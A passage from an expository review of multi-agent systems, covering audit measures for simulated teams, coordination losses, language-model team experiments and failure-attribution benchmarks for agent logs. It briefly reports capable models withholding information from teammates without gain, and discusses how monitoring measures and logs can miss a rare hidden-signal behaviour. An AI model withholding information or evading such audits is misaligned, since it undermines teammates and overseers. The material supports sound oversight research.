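- Private information flow is I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ) ÷ H(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ). It is meant to show whether agent i's information helps to predict agent j's action beyond what j's own information reveals.
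- Action coupling is I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ) ÷ H(Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ). It shows whether two agents' simultaneous actions go together in a way that their current observations don't explain.
- Directed influence is the average of I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ) over all steps, divided by the average of H(Aⱼ | τⱼ). It shows whether agent i's past helps to predict what agent j does next.

At the third step of the cautious tiger plan, an agent opens a door only if the two sounds it has heard agree. Its action has 1.56 bits of uncertainty. The second sound removes 0.75 bits, so observation use is 0.48. The first sound removes the remaining 0.82 bits, so history use is 1.

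Action coupling and directed influence can also differ sharply. Suppose two robots swap routes every morning, but nothing they observe shows whose turn it is to go left. Given only its current observation, each robot is equally likely to go left or right, but knowing one robot's route reveals the other's, so action coupling is 1. Directed influence is zero because each robot's own past already predicts its next route and the other's past adds nothing. Robot 1 would keep alternating routes even if robot 2 stopped.

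To allow for estimation error, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each run and recalculated the measures. They counted a property as present if the real value exceeded the average shuffled value for any agent under any combination of training method and network. They counted memory as helpful only if the memory gap was statistically significant and the recurrent agents also used their history.

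| Test problems | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving particles (MPE) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Battles (SMAX V1) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Battles (SMAX V2) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot bodies with several controllers (MaBrax) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, a card game | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchens (Overcooked V1) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
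| Kitchens (Overcooked V2) | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Agents used their history in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the score in only 16, or 43 per cent. Five of the other 21 scenarios were the original Overcooked kitchens, where agents see everything and should not need memory. Without those five, memory helped in half of the scenarios.

Some of the failures may be due to the training methods rather than the tasks. Hanabi is a standard test of reasoning from partial information because players cannot see their own cards, yet recurrent networks brought no significant gain. In one of the original kitchens, the recurrent team typically scored 220 points less than the memoryless one. The 43 per cent figure therefore describes what two popular training methods achieved, and a better method might make more use of memory. The Mars rovers result gives separate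 evidence that some standard problems require little memory.

How much history agents use also doesn't show how much it helps them. In one of the three particle tasks, a speaker that cannot move knows the goal and sends short messages to a listener. Memory raised the score by 14.8 points in this task, the largest gain of the three, but history use was only about 0.10. Directed influence was above 0.15, also the highest of the three, as expected when one agent guides another.

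### Auditing a trained team with these measures

A developer could use these measures to decide what to record. They would run the trained team in simulation, log everything and calculate the measures for each agent and pair of agents. If an agent's observation use is close to 1, an auditor can predict most of its actions from a log of its current observations. If its history use is high, the auditor also needs its earlier observations or the contents of its network's memory. If one agent has directed influence on another, the auditor will have to line up their logs. Repeating the calculation after an update would show whether the team now relies on different information.

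A team's observation use may also indicate how vulnerable it is to sensor problems. When Tessera and colleagues added noise to the observations in two particle tasks, the team with higher observation use lost more of its score, but two tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

Private information flow is difficult to interpret. When agents act separately, agent 2's action depends only on its own history and perhaps a random choice. Once that history is fully known, agent 1's information cannot improve the prediction, so the measure's exact value is zero. A positive result must come from an incomplete summary of agent 2's history or from estimation error. Shuffling agent 2's actions is not an adequate check, because it also breaks their connection with agent 2's own history. The measure was positive in one of the five original kitchens and in nine of 11 in the new version, whose designers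 deliberately hid information from teammates. It may therefore respond to hidden information, but a positive value does not prove that the information reached another agent.

The rule for counting a property as present is also lenient. A measure of pure symmetrical noise would exceed its own average about half the time, and would do so at least once in four independent attempts about 94 per cent of the time.

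All of these measures can miss rare behaviour because they average over ordinary runs. Suppose an agent normally chooses its route at random but always goes left when it sees a hidden signal that appears at one step in 10,000. The signal would explain about 0.0001 of the one bit of uncertainty in the agent's choice, far too little to notice. The measures also show only that actions and information are statistically related, not that one causes the other. They give a harmful habit the same score as a useful one.

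### The price of acting separately

Bhustali and colleagues measured how much worse separately acting agents do than a central planner. In their simulation, each of four agents maintains one component of a system. A component can be undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at each step its agent can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. Inspections are sometimes wrong. The system works as long as at least k of its four components work, so it has no redundancy when k is 4 and the most when k is 1.

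Four components are few enough for a central planner to find a nearly optimal plan. Bhustali and colleagues trained ten teams with each method and compared the best of each ten with this plan. The table gives average long-run costs for the seven methods in which agents choose their actions separately:

| Components that must work | Central plan | Separate choices | Extra cost | Loss | Best simple rule |
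|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 747.5 | 749.5 | 2.0 | 0.3% | 913.0 |
| Three | 303.9 | 310.5 | 6.6 | 2.2% | 358.5 |
| Two | 138.6 | 146.4 | 7.8 | 5.6% | 159.3 |
| One | 50.4 | 55.6 | 5.2 | 10.3% | 70.2 |

The trained teams always beat the best simple rule for inspecting and repairing. Their extra cost, as a percentage of the central plan's cost, grows with redundancy, and Bhustali and colleagues conclude that redundancy makes coordination harder. But part of that growth occurs because the central plan costs less as redundancy increases. The extra cost itself is highest when two components must work and falls when only one must.

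Their analysis of a two-component system shows why redundancy can lead to unnecessary repairs. Suppose both components have failed, each repair costs 2 and a system failure costs 20. Both agents should repair if the system needs both components, but one repair is enough if it needs only one. VDN gives each agent one score for repairing and one for doing nothing, regardless of what its teammate does. In both systems, the best fit scores repairing 20 ÷ 2 − 2 = 8 points higher than doing nothing, so both agents repair, and the team with the redundant system spends 4 instead of 2.

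Lack of information explains only part of the loss. One of the seven methods gives every agent everyone's information at run time, although each still chooses its own action. These agents could in principle follow the central plan exactly, but they still lost 6.8 per cent when only one component had to work, compared with 6.3 per cent for the best method with purely local information. Methods that learned a single central policy came within about 1 per cent of the central plan, so the main difficulty seems to be learning to coordinate separate choices. In the crate problem, by contrast, the team's 8 per cent loss came entirely from the agents having separate information.

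The true losses could be larger. Selecting the best of ten training runs makes each method look better than a typical run would. The central plan may not be optimal either, since its cost for the most redundant system is 50.4, while the planner's approximate lower limit is 43.7. The study also provides little evidence about larger systems, for which nobody can compute a central plan as a comparison.

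### Unfamiliar partners and partial updates

When only one component had to work, agents 1 and 2 in the best team with purely local information each repaired their component every five steps, starting at steps 7 and 4 respectively, while agents 3 and 4 let theirs fail. Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 could see the time or the other's component, but they had learned to rely on each other's regular repairs.

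Another training run may produce agents that behave differently. The best team from another method maintained only component 2. If a developer combined agent 1 from that team with agent 2 from a team that maintained only component 1, neither agent would make repairs.

Training doesn't prevent this, because each agent practises only with the partners it trains alongside. Even an arbitrary habit earns a good score if it suits those partners. A new partner may also lead the agent into situations that never came up in training. Tessera and colleagues cite earlier research that found such habits more robust when agents based them on what they observed. High action coupling can be a sign of a rigid habit, but their measures do not test agents with new partners. A developer can do that by combining agents from separate training runs.

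The same problem arises when a developer updates only part of a fleet. Suppose robots meet in random pairs and play the game that Sinha and colleagues describe. The old software always picks A, and the new software always picks B. Two old robots earn 2 points, two new ones earn 6, and a mixed pair loses 10. If a share p of a large fleet has the new software, the average score is

6p² + 2(1 − p)² − 20p(1 − p)

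With half the fleet updated, the average is −3. It is below zero when between about 9 and 76 per cent of the robots have the new software, and it doesn't exceed the original 2 points until about 86 per cent have it. The new software is better, but a gradual rollout would make the fleet perform worse for most of the transition.

The developer could avoid this by updating every robot while the fleet is idle. If some robots may be out of contact, each updated robot could keep picking A until it confirms that its partner also has the update. The developer could also train the new policy with old robots as partners, although that policy might have to give up some of the 6 points.

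If two robots ran different software versions, an auditor who replayed each robot's log against that robot's own version would find no fault in either. To find the mismatch, the auditor needs to know which version each robot was running, so every log should record it.

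## Controlled experiments with teams of language-model agents

The simulated agents described so far choose from a few actions in worlds whose rules the experimenter wrote. Language-model agents write text and call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs tests. Researchers study them by giving teams and single agents the same tasks and checking the answers.

### How a language-model team fits the Dec-POMDP

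A language model acts on the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. This text is its local history and consists of its instructions, the messages and tool results it has received, and what it has written. Calling a tool is an action, and the result is an observation. Sending a message is also an action, and the message becomes part of the recipient's next observation. The policy is the model and the software that runs it, because together they determine how likely each output is, given the text so far.

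The fit is imperfect, partly because a long run can overflow the context window. The software then drops older text, so the agent acts on only part of its history, like the simulated agents that used their last few observations. A language-model agent also has far more possible actions than an agent in the tiger problem, which has three. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 pieces.

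A more serious difference is that nobody has a written model of the world. A developer can't list the possible states of a software project or give the probability that a search will return a certain page. So no planner can calculate a joint policy's value in advance, and the developer has to run the team and count how often it succeeds.

CTDE needs only a way to run the team and score it, not a written model. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) uses it to train teams of planners, writers, reviewers, coders and testers. Each agent sees the task, the part of the document or code it must work on, its own notes (private information), and a running summary of the team's decisions (common information). The agents choose from a short list of action types, such as "plan", "draft", "test" and "repair".

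During training, a critic receives the full transcript and all tool results. The training program compares the team's result with an estimate of what the team would have achieved without one agent's action. If a reviewer's comment helps a coder fix a failing test, the reviewer's action gets some of the credit. The reward combines quality and speed with penalties for redundant messages and broken rules.

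Qiu and colleagues tested the team on 150 writing tasks and 120 coding problems, against a single model and a two-agent team built with AutoGen, a toolkit for conversations between agents:

| | Single model | AutoGen team | Trained team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tests passed | 61.3% | 68.1% | 74.6% |
| Writing score | 90.1% | 94.2% | 98.7% |
| Relative speed | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Turns taken | 14.2 | 11.3 | 8.6 |

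Replacing the team reward with local rewards lowered the writing score to 94.0 per cent, so the shared reward seems to matter. But the experiments didn't include a single model trained on similar rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from teamwork and how much from training. The coding lead over the AutoGen team is only about twice its standard error. The writing score covers headings, paragraphing, terminology and citation format, so a well-organised report full of false statements could score highly. The only description of the underlying model in the account of the training is "instruction-tuned", so it is hard to say how a current model would do.

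### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much broader comparison, with 260 combinations of model, task and team design. A journal version followed as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** three agents work without contact, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them.
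- **Centralised:** an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the task, directs three others for up to five rounds and combines their results.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other some messages.

The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Sonnet 3.7 was no longer available for the software repair and command-line tasks. These are the average success rates for three of the designs, with rates marked "about" calculated from rounded percentage changes:

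| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

The largest gain was in financial analysis, where the centralised team's success rate was 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent's. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Decentralised teams did almost as well in financial analysis, with a success rate of 60.9 per cent, and slightly outperformed the single agent in web research and office tasks.

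Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at Minecraft crafting, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The independent team's success rate was 70 per cent lower than the single agent's.

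Kim and colleagues aimed to give teams and single agents equal budgets, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of one), but their results imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. Overall, single agents succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time and centralised teams 46.3 per cent, so equal budgets should have given them nearly equal numbers of successes per 1,000 tokens. The reported values are 67.7 for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams. If the teams did use more tokens, some of their gains may come from the extra computation, and their losses occurred despite it.

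The paper also proposes a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. The rule matched 94 per cent of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. It did not hold for all the other tasks, since decentralised teams did better than a single agent that already completed 63 per cent of the office tasks.

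The statistical support is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The rule depends on an interaction between single-agent success and team size, which has a p-value of 0.004 in the basic analysis. (The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this strong if none existed.) The p-value rises to 0.105 after correcting for the fact that results from the same benchmark are related. The finding that survives the correction is that tasks that are easier for one agent are easier in general, which is little help in deciding whether to add more agents.

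Newer models probably exceed the success rates in the table, but it is less clear that they change the case for or against teams. Kim and colleagues tested three later models on web research. Single agents scored 45 per cent with GPT-5.2, 36 per cent with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 34 per cent with Gemini 3.0 Flash, while the best team for each model scored 48 to 50 per cent. Their formula selected the hybrid design for all three models, but it was not the best design for any of them.

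*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports customer-service results for 13 combinations of model and business, using newer small models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, teams succeeded 30.5 percentage points less often than single agents. About three-quarters of this gap came from runs that hit their limit before finishing.

### What the error factors measure

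Later papers cite the scaling study for the claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. Both figures still stand in the preprint's 2026 revision, but neither is a ratio of wrong answers. The revision defines two separate factors. The task-level factor is

A(task) = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

The trace-level factor is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the record of a run. The well-known figures are trace-level factors. They could not be task-level factors, because single agents failed 53.4 per cent of the time, so even a team that always failed would have a task-level factor of only 1.87.

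| Team | Trace-level factor | Task-level factor, from average success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above most of the values calculated from their own success rates. By either set of figures, independent teams fail somewhat more often than a single agent, and centralised teams fail about as often as a single agent.

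The trace-level factor is difficult to interpret. Independent agents have the highest value, yet the paper's error classification assigns them no coordination failures because they never coordinate. The factor also didn't predict success by itself once the analysis included the other measures. Each design has one value for all six benchmarks, so the analysis is unlikely to separate the factor's effect from the effects of other differences between designs.

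A third measure, the rate of factual errors, gives more modest evidence that checking helps. Teams in which agents checked one another's work, or an orchestrator checked it, made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6 per cent more.

### When each agent holds part of the answer

In the scaling study, any agent could have looked up what its teammates found. Hidden-profile tests, which social psychologists developed to study human groups, remove that possibility. Each participant receives shared facts that favour a wrong answer, and private facts that reveal the right one when combined with everyone else's.

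Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks, called HiddenBench. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people: West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know seven facts, including that West City has well-stocked hotels and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one private fact:

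| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge to West City |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which also has a driveway. No private fact looks decisive by itself, and the agents don't know that their teammates have different information.

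Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, teams chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. Typically, the agents discussed the facts they all had, agreed early and never asked what else their teammates knew. Li and colleagues found that larger groups did worse, and that a simple structured communication protocol helped substantially.

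The agents could have solved the problem by listing their facts in four short messages. They did not list them, even though the channel was reliable and sending messages carried no penalty.

People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups chose correctly 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.3 and 73.3 per cent. The absolute rates shouldn't be taken as typical of ordinary work, because the shared facts were designed to mislead. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to generate most of the tasks and kept only those that the model usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them.

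Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, used less misleading tasks. In two kinds of menu-planning task, two agents hold different information about ingredients and guests' tastes, given either as numbers or partly in words. In the third kind, a leader and two workers divide up ten jobs. Each agent knows its own resources and part of what the team shares. The agents talk for up to six rounds and earn a shared reward. The environment doesn't change while they talk, so Wang and colleagues treat each task as one joint decision, though they note it could be written as a Dec-POMDP.

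They compared each team with a single agent that received all the observations, correctly merged, and decided in one round. Scores are percentages of the highest possible reward, and an unworkable plan scores zero. In each pair, the team's score comes first:

| Model | Menus, numbers | Menus, partly words | Dividing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
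| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 / 95.7 | 65.0 / 75.6 | 60.1 / 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |

Separate information can lower a team's score even when the team beats a single well-informed agent, as two teams did at dividing jobs. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by giving every team member all the information and letting them talk as before. The GLM-4.7 team then scored 79.5, so discussion had added 21.0 points to the single agent's score and dividing the information had taken away 19.4. For GPT-5.1, discussion added 3.9 points and dividing the information took away 15.3. Comparing a team with one well-informed agent mixes these two effects, which can nearly cancel out.

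Some errors were not caused by missing information. When GPT-5.1 teams had a program that calculated the best plan from their estimates, they never submitted its exact plan for dividing the jobs. They scored 76.1, while the program's plans would have scored 96.7. Wang and colleagues, who also tested three Qwen3 models, switched off internal reasoning in every model, so models that reason at length before answering may do much better.

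Researchers disagree about whether the difficulty lies in sharing information or in combining it. Li and colleagues found that agents can use private facts once someone mentions them. *Silo-Bench* (2026), based on 1,620 experiments, reports that agents actively exchange information but fail to combine it. These findings may differ partly because HiddenBench agents don't know there is anything to ask about. An agent might also overlook a fact in its own documents. To separate this problem from poor communication, *TeamGym* (2026) gives some teams the key facts directly and others the documents that contain them.

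Agents that do communicate can give too much weight to the wrong message. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short even when they knew which member was the expert, because they compromised between its view and the others'. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports that one agent's wrong conclusion can lead a teammate to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have given the right one.

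Agents may also withhold information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models held back information although they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing improved their results. A Dec-POMDP assumes that all agents share the same reward, and telling them to pursue the same goal doesn't guarantee this.

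Many of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. However, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (October 2026) still describes current agents as unreliable at combining observations divided among them.

### A shared store for 128 agents

Larger teams produce more messages than any agent can read. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, replace direct messages with a searchable store, called ScaleMAS. An agent can do three things with it:

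1. It can publish a message that describes a piece of finished work, gives the result and the reasoning, and cites earlier messages or sources.
2. It can search the messages and receive a fixed maximum number of results.
3. It can open particular messages by their addresses.

No agent can edit or delete a message. Each message has a weight, s, which starts at zero and rises whenever a new message cites it:

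s ← s + α(1 − s)

If α were 0.5, for example, two citations would raise the weight to 0.75. Weights also decay over time, so messages the team stops citing fall in the rankings. The search adds a message's weight to a score for how well its words match the query.

Qi and colleagues tested the store with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and Claude-5-Sonnet. With Qwen, going from one agent to 16 raised the success rate from 38.1 to 65.3 per cent in web research and from 24.0 to 56.0 per cent in theorem proving. Adding more agents helped less in theorem proving, where success levelled off just below 60 per cent. In the Contradiction Audit test, agents search software documentation for 20 planted contradictions. One Qwen agent found 4.1 per cent of them, 16 found 29.4 per cent and 128 found 50.9 per cent. Two rival designs, which put the team's output into every agent's context, never found more than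 7 per cent. Qi and colleagues used 128 agents only with Qwen, and only for theorem proving and Contradiction Audit.

The contradiction scores need some caution because false reports carry no penalty, and a report counts if it includes the altered passage, even when paired with the wrong one. The version that the 128 agents searched has 160 passages, so a team could get full marks by reporting them all in 80 arbitrary pairs. The rival designs scored low under the same rule, which suggests that agents didn't do this, but the test doesn't show how many false alarms a person would have to check.

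Part of the gain also comes from letting agents keep notes. Four Qwen agents working separately succeeded at web research 38.0 per cent of the time. Giving each agent a private store for its notes raised this to 46.8 per cent, and letting the agents read one another's messages raised it to 55.1 per cent, so about half of the improvement came from sharing.

These results seem to conflict with the scaling study, in which extra agents quickly became a burden. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts that ten agents would need about 157 turns in total, nearly 22 times as many as one agent. Eight Qwen agents with the store took only about 5.4 times as many turns as one. Limiting how much each agent reads may explain some of the difference, but so may the different token budgets. Eight agents with the store used about 20 million tokens per web research question, while the scaling study used a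 few thousand reasoning tokens per attempt.

The store also makes a team less dependent on any one member. When one of eight agents failed at every step, the team found 19.4 per cent of the contradictions, the same as a team of seven agents with no failures. A team with an orchestrator lost more than half its score when each agent was absent from a fifth of the steps, because it could not work while the orchestrator was absent.

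### What each design leaves for an overseer

The designs also leave different records, assuming that the software saves every message:

| Design | What an overseer can read | What the messages leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One log, already in order | There are no messages to compare |
| Independent | Separate logs and a joined answer | Any reason for preferring one answer to another |
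| Centralised | The orchestrator's instructions and the reports it received | Whatever an agent found but didn't report |
| Decentralised | The whole debate | Facts that nobody mentioned |
| Shared store | Numbered messages with their citations | Messages that an agent read but didn't cite |

An orchestrator gives the overseer one convenient place to look, but its log contains summaries of other agents' work. To check a summary, the overseer needs the log of the agent that wrote it. This also applies to the orchestrator in the production research team discussed later.

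A debate can be misleading even when the transcript is complete. In the evacuation task, the transcript might show four agents weighing the same facts and agreeing on West City, with no sign of a mistake. The overseer would discover the facts missing from the debate only by comparing the transcript with what each agent knew at the start, so a developer who wants to catch this failure has to save those starting facts as well as the messages.

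The shared store comes closest to the records an auditor would want. Its numbering puts all published messages in one order, so the auditor doesn't have to reconcile the agents' clocks. The citations list the earlier work given as support for an answer. In web research with two agents, 9 per cent of correct answers relied on a teammate's evidence from a document the answering agent had never opened. With eight agents, the share was 24 per cent. An auditor with only the answering agent's record of opened documents would not find that evidence.

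Agents report for themselves which items they used. The store checks that each cited item exists and that the message explains how it helped, but not that the explanation is true. To find out what an agent read, the developer must log its searches and the messages it opened. Agents never see who wrote a message, which may help them judge it on its content. The overseer, however, needs the author's identity to trace a false claim to its source and begin attributing the failure.

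## Experiments on finding faults in team logs

When a team of language-model agents gives a wrong answer, its developer wants to know which agent to fix and where in the trace to look. Researchers call this task failure attribution. To test automated methods, they collect traces of failed runs, have people label the responsible agent and step in each, and count how often a method matches these labels.

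### Which step to blame

A trace often contains several mistakes, some of them harmless because another agent corrects them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, therefore look for the step at which failure became inevitable:

t* = the smallest t for which every possible continuation after step t ends in failure

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*.

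Suppose a user asks what theme park tickets will cost for four people. The park's website lists tickets at $430 each, so the right answer is $1,720. The team's writer agent cannot open websites.

| Step | Agent | Action | Can the team still succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Requests the price and tells the verifier to check it on the website | Yes |
| 2 | Researcher | Reports a price of $340 | Yes, because the verifier has yet to check it |
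| 3 | Verifier | Approves $340 without opening the website | No |
| 4 | Writer | Multiplies by four and answers $1,360 | No |

The researcher made the first mistake, but the team could still recover because the verifier's job was to catch such errors. Failure became inevitable at step 3, so the verifier is responsible. Without a verifier, failure would have been inevitable at step 2, and the researcher would be responsible.

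*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier definition that gives a different answer. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would turn failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Correcting either step 2 or step 3 would have produced $1,720, so the decisive mistake is the researcher's, at step 2. A method that always named the verifier in such cases would be correct under only one of the two definitions, although a developer would probably want to fix both agents.

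Both definitions are hard to apply literally because language models vary in their output, so almost any continuation has some chance of success. The writer might, for instance, recall the real price. The people who label the traces therefore have to judge what would probably have happened, and automated methods usually do the same. The judge model in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) estimates the effect of a correction from the log alone.

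### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues published the first set of labelled failures, called Who&When. It contains 184 logs from 127 systems that tried to answer questions requiring web research and other tools. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a particular task, and their logs average about nine steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed team with an orchestrator, and its 58 logs average about 52 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, nearly half an hour each, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels before they discussed the difficult cases.

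Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the faults in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

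These are the average accuracies, giving equal weight to the short and long logs and to tests with and without the correct answer:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and a different method was best at identifying the faulty step, at 14.2 per cent. Reading the whole log helped the model compare agents, but it picked the right step less often than a random guess would. On the long logs, none of the three basic methods found more than 8.8 per cent of the faulty steps, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps all three found close to none.

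A developer may need only the rough location of a fault. On the long logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the labelled step 43.1 per cent of the time. This is a loose test, since a window of 11 steps covers about a fifth of an average long log.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three most often blamed Magentic-One's web-browsing agent, as did the human annotators. A developer could therefore use the methods to decide which agent to improve first, even though they may well be wrong about any particular run.

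### What the logs left out

Chen and colleagues re-examined the 184 failures and concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of them (about 39) from the agents' outputs alone. Zhang and colleagues supply the standing instructions for the automatically assembled teams, but their logs do not show exactly what text each agent had received when it acted.

In the ticket example, an output-only log would contain the researcher's "$340" and the verifier's approval. It would not show whether the website had displayed $430, in which case the researcher misread it, or $340, in which case the website was wrong. Nor would it show whether the planner's request to check the price reached the verifier. As in the observation problems described earlier, different faults can produce the same log, and even a more skilled reader cannot tell them apart from the log alone. If 21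 per cent of the Who&When logs are ambiguous in this way, any method that scores above 79 per cent must have correctly guessed the annotators' choice in some of them.

To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues built a new benchmark, TraceElephant. They ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed. Two of the systems were Magentic-One and the program that had assembled the short-log teams. The third, SWE-Agent, is a single coding agent, whose planning, editing and tool-use components take the place of separate agents. Software placed between each system and its language model saved every request and reply. The traces also include the task, the agents' configuration, and the system's design and code.

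The most accurate method that read these traces without running anything used another agent, which could list all the outputs and then open the full input and output of any step. Using GPT-4o and given the correct answer to the task, this method identified the agent at fault 65.9 per cent of the time and the step at fault 30.3 per cent of the time. Without the correct answer, it scored 59.1 and 26.1 per cent.

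Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record:

| What the reading agent could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

They report that the full record improves accuracy by 22 per cent for agents and 76 per cent for steps in relative terms, or by 12 and 13 percentage points. A developer who saves only outputs loses nearly half of the correctly identified steps.

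Early mistakes were the hardest to find. For Magentic-One, accuracy in identifying the faulty step was 8 per cent when the fault lay in the first third of the trace, 19 per cent in the middle third and 52 per cent in the last. Yet most of this system's failures began early, often because the orchestrator had divided up the task badly, and the consequences appeared only many steps later.

### Running the system again

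Each TraceElephant failure comes with a working copy of the system, which makes it possible to test suspected errors. Chen and colleagues had the reading agent propose up to three suspect steps. For each one, they replayed the run to that step, altered the input of the agent acting there to steer it away from the suspected error, and checked the next three steps for signs of improvement.

This raised the accuracy for steps from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, or about seven more of the 220 failures matched to the right step. The accuracy for agents hardly changed, from 65.9 to 66.7 per cent. The replay stopped after three steps because longer runs introduced too much unrelated variation, so it did not establish whether the correction would have led to the right final answer. In the ticket example, it could confirm that the verifier opens the website when reminded to. That is useful evidence, but it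 doesn't show that failure was inevitable without the reminder.

Developers can also learn from runs that went differently by chance. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lines up repeated runs of the same team by the information obtained at each stage, such as a price or the structure of a database. A developer can then see where a failed run departed from a successful one and open the original log at that point. Yan, Wen and colleagues built the tool for people to use because they consider automated diagnosis too limited to replace human analysis.

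### How well people agree

Human labels are the standard for all these scores, so it matters how well the annotators agree. Chen and colleagues measured this before the three annotators discussed their answers, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, so their disagreement about steps was still 36 per cent of what chance would produce. It isn't clear how many traces these figures cover, because the paper also reports that the annotators divided the traces evenly among themselves in that round.

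The annotators later agreed on a single label for every failure. This makes scoring possible but hides cases where two answers were reasonable. A method gets no credit for picking a step that one expert originally preferred but the group then rejected.

### Results since 2025

In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, published a method that uses a causal graph to separate decisive errors from their consequences. It works as follows:

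1. A language model lists the steps that look like mistakes and gives its reasons.
2. It draws arrows between steps. An arrow from step p to step q means that p came first, that q would not have happened without p, and that p was enough to bring q about.
3. It uses the graph and the full log to pick a likely decisive step.
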